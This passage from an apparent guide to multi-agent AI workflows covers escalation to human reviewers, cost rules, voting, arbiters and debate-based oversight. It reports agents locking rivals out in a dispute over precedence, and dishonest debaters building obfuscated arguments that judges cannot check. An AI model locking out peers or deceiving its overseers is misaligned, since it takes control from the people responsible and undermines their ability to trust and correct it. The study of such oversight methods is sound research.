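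Waiting can also add to the cost of a review. If the damage grows by 300 while the claim is in a queue, the review costs 312 in total, and the threshold for the 5,000 decision rises to 8.2%. It may be better for the company to start with an action it can reverse, such as drying the floor without removing it, and let the reviewer decide the rest later.

### When reviewers are short of time

The threshold assumes that the company can buy as many reviews as it wants at 12 each. With a fixed number of reviewers, it should rank cases by what a review would save, (s − r) × L, and work down the list. These four invented claims show how this ranking can differ from one based on disagreement.

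| Claim | Agents' verdicts | Chance decision is wrong | Chance reviewer is wrong | Cost of an error | Saved by a review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| House fire | All refuse | 3% | 2% | 20,000 | 200 |
| Kitchen floor | Split | 10% | 2% | 500 | 40 |
| Unclear policy wording | Split | 50% | 45% | 500 | 25 |
| Spoiled food | Split | 40% | 2% | 60 | 23 |

All four reviews are worth 12. If there is time for only one, it should be the review of the house fire, on which the agents agree. The unclear wording has the highest chance of error but comes third because the reviewer would judge it little better than the agents.

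If some reviews take longer than others, the company should rank claims by the saving per hour of review. If the fire claim took five times as long to review as the kitchen floor claim, it would be no more urgent. The company can also use the list to decide when to hire. If the last claim that reviewers have time for saves 40, the next would probably save nearly as much, and reviewing it would cost 12. Claims arrive one at a time, so in practice the company needs a cutoff. If it can review 5% of claims, it can set the cutoff at the saving that the top 5% of last month's claims exceeded.

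Reviewers can also save time by judging only part of a case. In *When Should Humans Step In?*, Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026) divided the assessment of research papers into ten aspects, such as originality and clarity. A language model rated every aspect, and a selection rule chose a few for human judgment. A statistical model then used the ratings and the human judgments to predict the paper's average reviewer score on a ten-point scale. The data covered 3,408 papers submitted to the machine learning conference ICLR.

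The best rule favoured aspects on which human judgments varied in ways that the AI's ratings did not predict and that helped to predict the final score. The size of the gap between the AI's ratings and the human ratings does not matter. If the AI rates every paper two points too high but ranks them as people do, a program can subtract two points without human review.

With GPT-5 mini's ratings alone, the predictions were off by about 0.70 points on average. Adding human judgments of three aspects reduced the error to 0.475, about the same as the 0.481 from human judgments of all ten. Tan and colleagues also tried choosing the aspects on which they expected the AI and the human to disagree most. When they chose two aspects this way, the predictions were 0.08–0.14 points worse than with their best rule.

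A fixed checklist worked as well as the study's rule for choosing aspects, because the best three were the same for every paper (whether the evidence supports the claims, originality and significance). A language model extracted the human judgments from the reviews that came with the scores, which probably made the predictions look better than they would be in use. The rule also never chose ethics, because fewer than 4% of reviews discussed it. Tan and colleagues recommend that people always judge such matters, whatever the ranking, and that they review a random sample of cases in full.

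An insurer could ask the reviewer just one question, such as whether the corrosion noted in the plumber's invoice means that the leak was slow. If this cut the cost of a review from 12 to 4, the threshold would fall from 4.4% to 2.8%, and more claims would be worth reviewing. The saving may be smaller, though, because the reviewer may have to read most of the file to answer that question.

### Letting agents decide when to ask

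Many agents decide for themselves when to ask a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested how eight models make this choice, using records of real decisions such as loan approvals and hotel cancellations. Each model read a case and a statistic showing how predictable such cases were, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700. The model made a prediction, then chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person. The researchers used these choices to estimate the accuracy at which each model would escalate half the time.

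| Model | Accuracy at which it escalates half the time |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 53% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% |
| GPT-5 nano | 91% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% |

The values over 100% come from extending a fitted line, and mean that the model tended to escalate even when the statistic was very reliable. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold. The larger Qwen model was more cautious than the smaller one, but the larger GPT-5 model was much less cautious than the smaller one. If any model on a panel could send a case to a person, the most cautious model would largely determine how many cases reviewers saw.

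The models also misjudged their own accuracy, usually by overestimating it. GPT-5 mini estimated its accuracy at 80% on average, close to the actual 78%, but its estimates for different types of case ranged from 38 percentage points too low to 27 too high. A constant bias shifts the threshold by the same amount, so an AI insurance agent that overestimates its accuracy by 3 points would act on claims with up to a 7.4% chance of error when the company had intended a maximum of 4.4%.

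Instructions helped some models decide when to escalate to a person. When an error costs four times as much as a review, a model should escalate whenever its accuracy is below 75%. GPT-5 mini made the right choice 65% of the time by default, 76% when the prompt stated the costs, and 87% when it also had more time to reason. For Qwen3.5-9B, stating the costs or adding reasoning time made almost no difference alone, but doing both raised the share of right choices from 62% to 79%.

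DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then trained Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that multiplied the error rate by the cost. The trained model made nearly every choice correctly, even on film recommendations, which were not in its training. But this worked only if the prompt included the accuracy. Without it, the model made up a figure, typically 75–85%, and when errors cost four times as much as reviews, it chose correctly only 48–68% of the time.

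Newer models may have different thresholds, so a company should measure them again whenever it changes models. It is safer to let an ordinary program apply the cost rule, since the arithmetic is easy. The program still needs a good estimate of how likely the panel is to be wrong, and the obvious source is the panel's record on past cases.

### Turning a panel's probabilities into a set of answers

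Conformal prediction uses labelled past cases to build sets of answers that contain the right one at a chosen average rate. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *From Debate to Decision*, apply it to panels in four steps:

1. Three models answer a question separately and then debate it for three more rounds. In every round, each model gives a probability for each possible answer.
2. A program averages the models' probabilities into one pooled probability per answer.
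3. The program uses past questions with known answers to calculate a cutoff.
4. For a new question, it keeps every answer whose pooled probability reaches the cutoff. If one answer remains, the system acts on it. If several remain, a person receives them as a shortlist. If none remains, a person reviews the whole case.

Suppose three AI agents assess an insurance claim and assign probabilities of 95%, 90% and 55% to "pay". The pooled probability is 80% for "pay" and 20% for "refuse". If the cutoff is 15%, both answers stay in the set and the claim goes to a reviewer. A vote count would not have sent it to review, because all three agents favour paying. If the third agent had assigned 80% to "pay", the pooled probability of "refuse" would have been 11.7%, below the cutoff, and the system would have paid the claim.

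The insurer sets the cutoff using the panel's record. Suppose it has 199 past claims with known answers and wants its sets to contain the right answer 95% of the time. For each claim, it looks up the pooled probability that the panel gave to the right answer. It sorts these probabilities from highest to lowest and takes the 190th as the cutoff. If a new claim resembles the old ones, it is equally likely to take any of the 200 places in a ranking that includes it, so the right answer has at least a 190/200 = 95% chance of reaching the cutoff. For n past cases and an allowed miss rate α, the cutoff is at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up.

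The calculation does not require the agents' probabilities to be accurate. If the agents are overconfident, they sometimes give the right answer a very low probability, which lowers the cutoff and makes the sets larger. The company then has to review more cases.

### How many unanimous errors the sets caught

Wang and colleagues tested the method with a panel of Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B on eight subjects from MMLU Pro, where each question has up to ten options. The models initially disagreed on 1,963 of the 4,158 test questions. By the last round, they had all agreed on a wrong answer to 469 of these (23.9%). They had agreed on a wrong answer from the start on another 117 questions, which makes 586 unanimous errors.

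With a 95% target, the final sets contained more than one answer for 81.9% of the 586 unanimous errors, so these cases would have gone to a person. They also flagged 31.9% of the 3,434 correct agreements. About 30% of the flagged agreements were therefore wrong, compared with about 4% of the rest. At the insurer's prices, reviewing the roughly 1,095 correct agreements would cost about 13,000, while the 480 errors caught would have cost 240,000.

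The averages hide large differences between subjects. In this table, the first two columns of numbers describe the final round. The last column shows how many questions the system would automate if it acted as soon as any round produced a single answer.

| Subject | Wrong agreements flagged | Correct agreements flagged | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | 97.5% | 95.9% | 6.2% |
| Health | 88.1% | 69.3% | 34.2% |
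| Chemistry | 82.5% | 18.8% | 78.8% |
| Mathematics | 11.4% | 0.6% | 98.2% |

In law, the method caught nearly all the unanimous errors because it flagged nearly everything. It automated only 6.2% of questions and could hardly distinguish right agreements from wrong ones. In mathematics, it missed 31 of 35 unanimous errors because the models were as confident in them as in their correct answers. The method worked best in chemistry, where it flagged most of the errors and few of the correct agreements.

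Simple thresholds did nearly as well overall. A rule that acted only when the leading answer had a pooled probability of at least 95% flagged 79.4% of unanimous errors and 26.8% of correct agreements. A threshold on entropy, tuned on past questions, flagged 80.0% of unanimous errors and 35.1% of correct agreements. The results differed more within individual subjects, and in chemistry the tuned thresholds flagged only 62–67% of unanimous errors.

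Conformal prediction adds the shortlist and a guarantee about how often it contains the right answer. The shortlist is useful when it is short. The final sets averaged 1.8 answers in chemistry but 6.9 out of ten in law. On a yes-or-no question, the set doesn't help a reviewer, because a set with both answers rules nothing out. With a cutoff of 15%, the insurer's rule is the same as acting whenever one answer has a probability above 85%.

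### What the guarantee does not cover

The 95% guarantee applies to the sets, averaged over all cases, so the share of automated decisions that are right can be lower. If the system handles 1,000 claims and automates 100 of them, the guarantee allows about 50 sets to miss the right answer. All 50 could be among the automated claims, in which case half of the automated decisions would be wrong. Automated answers were much better than this in Wang and colleagues' test, where 90.0–96.8% of the answers settled before the last round were right, depending on the subject. The lowest figure was for law and is based on only about 30 questions.

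The guarantee also does not apply separately to each group of cases. An insurer's sets could contain the right answer for 98% of ordinary leaks but only 60% of unusual ones and still average 95%. The guarantee holds only for a round the company chose in advance. Acting at the first round that produces a single answer gives the system several chances to settle on a wrong one, and Wang and colleagues offer no guarantee for that policy.

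The past cases must also resemble the new ones. The guarantee can fail if a flood brings in unfamiliar claims, or if the model or the agents' instructions change. The company would then need newly checked cases to calculate a new cutoff.

A stricter guarantee doesn't solve these problems. When Wang and colleagues raised the target to 99%, the final sets grew to an average of 9.2 answers in law and 8.3 in physics, and the system automated no law questions. The cutoff now depended on the worst 1% of past cases, in which the models had confidently agreed on a wrong answer and given the right one almost no probability. Keeping the right answer in those sets required a cutoff so low that almost every answer passed. In most subjects, debate made this worse by increasing the models' confidence in their remaining errors.

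### A budget for wrong actions

A company may care more about how often the system makes a wrong automatic decision than about what the sets contain. The same group limits these decisions directly with a wrong-action budget, the largest share of all cases in which the company will accept one. With 10,000 claims and a budget of 2%, the system may make up to 200 wrong automatic decisions. Escalated claims don't count towards the 200.

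*Budgeted Act-or-Defer Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation with Local Reliability Bounds* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) describes each round of a debate by two numbers, the pooled probability of the leading answer and its lead over the runner-up. A program finds the 128, 256 and 512 past debates with the most similar numbers and calculates, for each group, how often the leading answer was right. From each rate it subtracts one safety margin because the past debates were not identical to the new one, and another because the sample is limited. It uses the highest of the three results as a lower bound on the reliability of the current answer. If this bound is high enough, the system acts. Otherwise the agents debate for another round, and if the bound is still too low after four rounds, the case goes to a person.

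The budget determines how high the bound must be. The researchers set aside 3 percentage points for the risk that the past cases are misleading and 2 for information lost by reducing a debate to two numbers. A 15% budget leaves 10 points as the allowed chance of error, so the system acts only if the bound is at least 90%.

The method needs many past cases. With four rounds and three sample sizes, the margin for a limited sample of k debates is:

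√(ln(12/0.03) / 2k)

This is 15 percentage points for 128 debates and 7.6 for 512. Even if the leading answer is right in all 512 debates, the bound cannot exceed 92.4%. A budget of 10% requires a bound of 95%, so the system can never act, however good the agents are. The table shows how much the system automated on three sets of test questions.

| Wrong-action budget | MMLU Pro | BIG-Bench Hard | ARC-Challenge |
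|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 15% | 29.8% | 74.9% | 0% |
| 20% | 48.8% | 80.3% | 74.4% |
| 30% | 64.1% | 84.0% | 97.3% |

The system never exceeded its budget, but it often escalated far more than the budget required. On ARC-Challenge, the panel's final answers were wrong on only about 5% of questions, so the panel could have answered them all within a 10% budget. The method instead sent every question to a person. An insurer that wanted a lower bound of 95.6%, to match the 4.4% threshold, would need about 1,550 similar past claims with no errors among them.

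The paper's main results look more impressive than they are. Wang and colleagues report that wrong actions used only 9–12% of the method's budget on four of the six benchmarks. But they had chosen each budget so that wrong actions used less than 10% of it in trials on the training data, which largely explains the result. The budget for MMLU Pro was 38%, more than twice the panel's own error rate of 16%. When they tuned a simple confidence threshold to automate the same share of cases, its accuracy was almost identical to the method's.

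Still, the method lets a company state before deployment how much error it will accept, and shows when the company has too little data to support that limit. The guarantee depends on assumptions that the company can test but not prove, mainly that debates with similar numbers are about equally reliable. Every error also counts equally against the budget. An insurer would need separate budgets for spoiled food and house fires, or the system might make all its allowed errors on the claims where mistakes cost most.

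### Escalating in stages

A case can pass through more specialised agents before it reaches a person. *Constrained Process Maps for Multi-Agent Generative AI Workflows* (Joshi and Rudow, 2026) describes a workflow of this kind, built to check whether a chatbot's responses about suicide and self-harm were safe. The first agent labelled each response as safe, unsafe or uncertain. A triage agent sent any response not labelled safe to a risk agent or a legal agent, and cases that remained uncertain went to a person. Every agent used GPT-5. In some versions, each agent judged the response three or five times, and the workflow used the majority label.

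The workflow and a single agent were each run five times on 112 responses, 44 of them unsafe. The table gives the averages.

| | Single agent | Stages, one judgment each | Stages, five judgments each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 69.8% | 88.0% | 84.3% |
| Cases sent to a person | 17.2 | 0.2 | 4.2 |
| Unsafe responses labelled safe | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Safe responses labelled unsafe | 14.8 | 11.2 | 12.0 |
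| Time | 17.7 s | 12.3 s | 83.6 s |

The accuracy figures appear to count every escalated case as a failure, which penalises the single agent for escalating. Among the cases that each system decided itself, the single agent was right about 84% of the time and the one-judgment workflow about 89%, a smaller improvement than in the table.

The cost rule gives a clearer comparison. The one-judgment workflow saved 17 reviews and avoided 3.6 false alarms, but it missed 0.8 more unsafe responses, or one for every 21 reviews saved. A hospital would surely pay for 21 reviews to stop a chatbot from encouraging self-harm. But the difference in missed responses is too small to be reliable, so a larger test is needed to show whether the workflow misses more.

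The design is also weak at its first stage, because if the first agent labels a response safe, the risk and legal agents never see it. With three or five judgments per agent, nearly all the unsafe responses that got through had received both "safe" and "unsafe" votes, but the majority rule discarded the minority votes. Joshi and Rudow suggest lowering the threshold for escalation, so that two "unsafe" votes out of five would send a response to the next stage.

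## Settling or discarding conflicts without a person

A workflow that sends people only the conflicts worth their time must settle or discard the rest automatically. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) recommends starting with the simplest pattern that could work. The simplest way to settle a conflict is usually a majority vote.

### Majority votes

A majority vote needs only the agents' answers, and works best when the agents are about equally accurate and make different mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026) tested a panel of 15 models that met neither condition, using 305 four-option multiple-choice questions about Colombian law.

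| | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| Average of the 15 models | 74.6% |
| Majority vote | 84.3% |
| Best single model (Gemini 3.1 Pro) | 90.5% |
| At least one model right | 98.4% |

The vote beat 11 of the 15 models but lost to the top four, because weaker models outvoted stronger ones. When the models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. Kohli found a similar gap on two other sets of questions, where the best of nine models scored 84.2% on one and 91.2% on the other, while the vote scored 77.7% and 88.7%.

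Manrique and colleagues conclude that majority voting doesn't help, but that depends on what it is compared with. If a company has no test questions, it doesn't know which model is best, and voting would work better than picking a model at random. Once it has a few hundred checked answers, it can find the best model and follow that one instead.

They also argue that the panel collectively "knows" the answer to 98.4% of the questions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if 15 models guessed independently at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵).

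### Weighting votes by accuracy

A weighted vote gives more accurate agents more influence. If the agents err independently, the best weight for an agent with accuracy p is log(p/(1 − p)), and adding these weights is the same as multiplying odds. Suppose valid and invalid claims are equally common, agent C is right 90% of the time, and agents A and B are each right 80% of the time. C answers "refuse", with odds of 9 to 1. A and B answer "pay", with odds of 4 to 1 each, or 16 to 1 together. The weighted vote therefore favours paying by 16 to 9, which is a 64% probability that paying is correct. This probability is more useful than the verdict alone, because the 36% chance of error is far above the 4.4% threshold for human review.

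Suppose that A and B always give the same answer. Their two votes then provide only as much evidence as one, with odds of 4 to 1, so the evidence favours refusing by 9 to 4. The weighted vote picked the wrong side because it treated A and B as independent.

Balasubramanian, Podkopaev and Kasiviswanathan (2026) prove in *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* that adding judges does not always solve this problem. In their example, every judge is better than chance, but the judges sometimes lean towards the wrong answer together. A standard weighted vote treats this agreement as strong evidence and keeps making errors however large the panel becomes. A rule that also accounts for how the judges' votes depend on each other makes almost none. With six models as judges, their version of such a rule beat the standard methods at judging relevance, toxicity and summaries.

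The weights require an estimate of each agent's accuracy. The Dawid–Skene method, from 1979, produces one without an answer key:

1. Treat the majority's answers as provisionally correct.
2. Estimate each agent's error rates by comparing its answers with these.
3. Use the error rates to recalculate the most likely answer to each case.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the answers stop changing.

Shared errors mislead this method too. If A and B often make the same mistake, they appear accurate because they agree, while C appears unreliable for contradicting them. Kohli measured the gap between the nine models' actual accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. Dawid–Skene and accuracy-weighted voting closed at most 11% of that gap, even when the correct answers were available to set the weights.

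*Beyond Majority Voting* (2025) describes methods that use the correlations between models' answers and reports that they consistently beat a majority vote. This gives reason to doubt Manrique and colleagues' claim that no rule could recover the right answers without an answer key, since majority vote is the only rule they report results for. But beating the vote is a weak test when the best single model also beats it.

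### When an arbiter should overturn the majority

An arbiter reads the conflicting outputs, usually with the agents' reasons, and chooses between them. Unlike a vote, it can side with a minority. *Minority Sentinel* (He, Qiao and colleagues, 2026) examines when it should. Three agents, running GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5, debated 1,754 questions from six benchmarks. They ended split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone agent was right on 175 of these, about one in four.

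Minority Sentinel is a small statistical classifier that estimates the chance that the lone dissenting agent is right. It uses 22 features of the debate, such as how often agents endorsed each side, whether the lone agent introduced new arguments, and whether others changed their answers without giving a substantive reason. It overturns the majority only if this estimate is high enough.

| Method | Correct overturns | Wrong overturns | Change in accuracy (percentage points) |
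|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the lone agent | 175 | 511 | −19.2 |
| GPT-4o as arbiter | 70 | 94 | −1.4 |
| Minority Sentinel | 39 | 9 | +1.7 |

He and colleagues attribute GPT-4o's failure to blind spots it shares with the agents. It may also have intervened too readily. Its overturns were right 43% of the time, well above the 26% expected from random overturns, so an arbiter with a stricter standard might have helped. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a newer one may judge better.

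The classifier's gain is probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers chose a separate threshold for each benchmark on the same predictions they used to score the system. With the best single threshold for all six benchmarks, the gain was 1.1 points. Eight of the 22 features were GPT-4o's ratings of the debate, but the system still made 32 correct and 7 wrong overturns without them.

Even with tuned thresholds, Minority Sentinel failed to recover 136 of the 175 correct minority answers. At the insurer's prices, having a person review all 686 splits would cost 8,232, and correcting 175 errors would save 87,500. Overturning the majority automatically therefore makes most sense when no reviewer is available. When reviewers are available but busy, the classifier's estimates could help decide which splits they see first.

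An arbiter's job is easier if it has a narrow question to answer. Anthropic had 45 agents search 15 open-source software projects for security flaws and review each other's findings. A separate arbiter decided only whether each reported flaw was new and valid.

### Precedence and vetoes

With fixed precedence, the designer ranks the agents' roles in advance, and the higher-ranking role's output stands. For example, the coverage agent might have the final say on what a policy covers. This is fast and predictable, but if the higher-ranking agent is wrong, the others' objections can't change the result. The ranking should therefore reflect measured accuracy or real authority. In the Colombian test, giving Gemini 3.1 Pro precedence would have been 6 points more accurate than the vote. The same ranking would also have worked for most subjects, because the models ranked similarly across the ten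 areas of law.

Giving one agent a leadership title may not help much on its own. When Anthropic had groups of agents build a computer game, appointing one as chief executive made little difference to the result.

If nobody sets an order of precedence, agents may fight over it. In an Anthropic experiment, three agents were each told to rewrite the same code in a different language. Most runs with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or without a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one agent had locked out the others. Agents that made peace often asked for a person to intervene, which was the right outcome because none of them had the authority to choose the language.

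A veto rule lets any one agent block an action. Suppose each of five agents objects to 5% of sound actions, independently of the others. All five let a sound action through with probability 0.95⁵ ≈ 77%, so the veto blocks about 23% of sound actions. With ten agents, it would block about 40%. For five agents to block only 5% of sound actions, each could object to no more than about 1% of them.

The workflow could require more than one objection, but it would then miss more unsound actions. The table assumes that each agent independently objects to 60% of unsound actions.

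| Objections needed to block an action | Sound actions blocked | Unsound actions let through |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 22.6% | 1.0% |
| Two of five | 2.3% | 8.7% |
| Three of five | 0.1% | 31.7% |

Whether one objection or two should be needed to block a proposal depends on how much a mistake costs. Suppose a workflow proposes to tear out 1,000 kitchen floors, 20 of them without good reason, and a person reviews every blocked proposal. Letting a single agent block a proposal causes about 200 more reviews than requiring two objections, at a cost of 2,400. It also prevents about 1.5 more wrong demolitions, which saves about 7,700 if each costs 5,000. If each cost only 500, the saving would be about 770, and requiring two objections would be better.

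If the five agents always object to the same actions, they are equivalent to one agent, so the veto would block only 5% of sound actions but let through 40% of unsound ones.

### Checks that don't depend on the agents' opinions

An outside check uses a test or database query, rather than another agent's judgment, to evaluate the conflicting outputs. If two agents disagree about whether a storm hit a town, the workflow can look up the weather records. Such a check can also reject every agent's answer, which a vote cannot do.

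In *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, Carlini describes 16 agents that wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into a form a computer can run. When they tried to compile the core of the Linux operating system, they all found the same fault, fixed it separately and overwrote each other's fixes. Carlini solved this with a script that randomly chose most of the files to compile with GCC, an established compiler, and compiled the rest with the agents' compiler. If the result failed, the script switched some of the remaining files to GCC to narrow down the source of the fault. The agents could then work on different faults in different files. Some pairs of files worked separately but failed together, so checking each agent's output alone would not have been enough.

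Carlini warns that the test has to be nearly perfect, because agents will otherwise solve the wrong problem. Late in the project, new features often broke old ones until Carlini added stricter automatic tests. A check can also settle only part of a dispute. For example, weather records can confirm that there was a storm, but not that it spoiled the food.

The 1,000-agent proof of Fermat's Last Theorem used outside checks for correctness and simple rules for dividing the work. Martin describes one lead agent that assigned parts of the proof to 999 helpers, which were told to ask the lead about unclear tasks. The helpers claimed tasks in a database that could handle simultaneous entries. Each agent worked on its own copy of the project and submitted finished proofs to the shared version, where a grader checked them. The agents did not have to vote on whether a proof was right, because a computer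 could check every step.

If two agents prove the same statement in different ways, either proof is acceptable. Similarly, an insurer can use a program to settle disagreements about dates, sums and policy limits, but no program can determine with the same certainty whether a pipe leaked suddenly.

### Another round of work

A workflow can also have its agents debate the conflict. Fan, Yoon and Ji (2026), in *iMAD*, tested debate on six sets of questions using Gemini 2.0 Flash. Compared with a single agent, a three-agent debate corrected a wrong answer on 5–19% of questions and replaced a correct answer with a wrong one on 3–14%. It used roughly four to six times as many tokens.

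Fan and colleagues' system, iMAD, starts a debate only when it is likely to help. One agent first answers the question, argues for a plausible alternative and rates its confidence in both. A small classifier then checks the text for signs of hesitation, such as hedging, and decides whether to start a debate. Fan and colleagues trained the classifier on two datasets that they did not use for testing.

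| Questions | Single agent | Debate every time | iMAD | Tokens per question, debate every time | Tokens per question, iMAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 71.3% | 76.4% | 84.8% | 3,446 | 1,025 |
| Medical exams (MedQA) | 76.6% | 81.9% | 82.0% | 4,034 | 1,300 |
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 86.8% | 89.5% | 89.2% | 3,348 | 1,010 |

On mathematics problems, iMAD did much better than debating every question because it skipped most of the debates that would have turned a right answer into a wrong one. On MMLU, it skipped about half of the debates that would have helped. Fan and colleagues explain that wrong answers to these short factual questions often sounded fluent and confident, so the classifier found few signs of hesitation.

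iMAD decides from a single agent's answer, before any conflict between agents exists. To apply the idea to conflicts, a company would need a set of past disputes with known answers, and would have to run a debate on each one to learn which kinds benefit.

### Default actions

A default is an action that the workflow takes whenever its agents disagree, such as refusing a payment or leaving code unchanged. It requires no judgment about which agent is right, so it is useful when a wrong action could do serious harm and waiting would do little harm. However, it doesn't resolve the disagreement, and a default that seems safe can cause many errors.

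For example, an insurer might refuse every disputed claim. If the errors of agents A and B have a correlation of 0.4, the agents disagree on 1,080 of the 10,000 claims. If four in five claims are valid, and the agents are equally accurate on valid and invalid ones, 864 of the disputed claims are valid. Refusing every disputed claim would cause 864 errors, compared with 540 if a coin toss decided each one. At 500 each, the 864 errors would cost 432,000, whereas reviewing all the disputed claims would cost 12,960.

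The default also determines who bears the risk when a claim is uncertain. Refusing the claim protects the insurer's money at the householder's expense. A temporary hold is fairer if the insurer tells the householder about it and sets a deadline after which the claim goes to a person, because a hold without a deadline can become a refusal that nobody decided on.

### When a workflow may discard an output

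A workflow can safely drop an output that cannot change the decision. Duplicates are the clearest case. According to DAPLab's *Prove2Me* (2026), agents duplicated work in early attempts at the Fermat proof. Carlini assigned one agent to merge duplicate code.

A duplicate verdict can still be evidence, so the workflow should record how many agents reached it and what information they had. Matching outputs from copies of one model may be weak evidence, however. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 18 of 30 agents independently gave a new code branch the same name.

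An output is outdated if information it relies on has since changed in a way that matters to the decision, not merely because it is old. If C objects to a claim because of the plumber's invoice, a newer photograph of the kitchen does not make the objection outdated. If the plumber corrects the invoice, C should reassess the claim before the workflow discards C's first answer.

Differences in wording are also safe to ignore if both versions would lead to the same action. "Pay 500" and "approve a payment of 500" are equivalent, but "pay 500 once the plumber confirms the date" adds a condition.

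A workflow should not discard a lone objection to an irreversible action. Even if only 5% of such objections are right, ignoring one before a demolition has an expected loss of 5% × 5,000 = 250, about 20 times the cost of a review. The lone agent may also be the only one with the decisive fact. Anthropic gave groups of four agents hidden profile tasks, in which the decisive facts are spread among the members. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17–36% for groups running other models. Single agents with all the facts were right nearly every time.

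Conflicts over values should also stay visible to people, because discarding either agent's output sets a company policy without the knowledge of those responsible for it.

Neglecting a conflict can suppress agents' outputs as effectively as a rule that discards them. In the game-building experiment, groups of 80 agents running Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, respectively, but completed few of them. The changes often conflicted, and the agents then abandoned them. Most newer models avoided this largely by keeping to their own files. A workflow should therefore make an agent or a person responsible for every unresolved conflict.

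### What to log

In addition to the agents' answers and any later changes to them, the workflow should log:

- the rule that settled the conflict, with the weights or thresholds in force at the time
- the result of any outside check and the version of the data it used
- every discarded output in full, with the reason for discarding it and the output that replaced it
- the action that followed, and how long the company has to reverse it

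If a random audit of these records shows that the arbiter is wrong more often than the majority it overturns, the company can restrict the arbiter or stop using it.

Discarded work can also be useful later. Anthropic reports that the failed early attempts at the Fermat proof supplied about 7% of the finished proof's lines, not counting boilerplate.

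## Debates in which a human judge decides

A reviewer who receives two conflicting outputs may lack the time or expertise to work through the whole case. In a judged debate, two AI systems argue opposite sides and a person or weaker model decides. The two systems argue to convince the judge, whereas agents in a multi-agent debate argue to improve their own answers.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way to train AI systems on questions too hard for people to judge directly. Two systems see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which system gave more information that was true and useful. Because one system's win is the other's loss, each gains by exposing the other's mistakes.

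*AI Safety via Debate* gives the example of two systems debating where someone should go on holiday. One answers Alaska and the other Bali. The first objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The debate follows this single line of objection and reply until neither side expects to change the judge's mind, without covering everything relevant to the choice, such as beaches or weather.

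The human judge's verdicts serve as rewards in training, and the trained system can then answer without a debate. A workflow can instead use debate to settle conflicts as they arise, usually with agents not trained to debate.

### Narrowing a dispute to one step

Suppose agents A and B disagree about the total of 1,024 repair invoices. A states a subtotal for each half of the pile. If A's total is wrong, then either the subtotals don't add up to it or at least one of them is wrong too, and B points out the bad addition or a wrong subtotal. If B disputes a subtotal, A splits that half again, and after ten rounds only one invoice is in dispute, which a person can read. If A's total is right, B can't win, because whichever halves B disputes, the last invoice is one that A has recorded correctly. Irving and colleagues use the same halving procedure to settle a dispute about how many prime numbers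 lie in a huge range.

Disputes about reasoning can narrow in a similar way. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large software change. The reviewing agent says that a function returns the wrong value. The coding agent traces the function step by step, and the reviewer challenges a step that relies on an existing code library. The coding agent cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company runs a different version. A person can check the version number without understanding the rest of the change.

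In theory, the judge has to read very little. In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) analyse a procedure in which one debater writes down every step of a computation and the other points to a wrong step. If the computation has m steps, each combining two inputs, the judge needs to read at most log₂ m + 3 bits. For about a million steps, that is 23 bits: 20 to identify the chosen step, two for its inputs and one for its claimed result. The proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power and that the judge never makes a mistake.

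Irving and colleagues tested the idea with programs in place of people. Two debaters saw a handwritten digit and revealed six of its pixels to a judge, one at a time. One debater argued for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. The judge identified 59.4% of digits from six random pixels, but the honest debater won 88.9% of the debates. Its win rate fell to 74.4% when the dishonest debater didn't have to name its digit in advance, which is another reason to record each agent's answer before the argument begins.

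### Arguments too long to check

Debate assumes that it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report a serious problem with this assumption. When people debated physics questions, a dishonest debater could often build a long argument that both sides knew was wrong, but neither could find the mistake.

One example is a debate about a very large number that is known to have factors, although finding them is extremely hard. The dishonest debater claims that it has none, arguing that there is no factor below some value X and none above it. The honest debater knows that at least one of these statements is false, but would have to find a factor to say which. Checking steps at random doesn't help much. If one of 1,000 steps is wrong, a judge who checks 20 of them has a 2% chance of finding it.

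A judge might recognise the trick in this example, but Barnes and Christiano could build such arguments for every physics question they were studying, and couldn't find a reliable way to tell them from honest ones. Honest arguments were also long. Two each had about 30 steps when less than half of the argument was written out, and the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a single step to side with the honest debater.

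One solution is to make the debater write out the whole argument in steps that a person could check, as in the protocols in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023). However, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that the written-out argument can be too long for an AI system to produce, even when the system's own reasoning is short.

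Prover-estimator debate, from the 2025 paper by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, takes another approach. It gives the two sides different jobs:

1. The prover gives an answer and divides the argument for it into smaller claims.
2. The estimator gives a probability that each claim is true.
3. The prover picks a claim whose probability it considers wrong, and says whether the figure is too high or too low.
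4. The two repeat the process on that claim until they reach a question that a person can judge.

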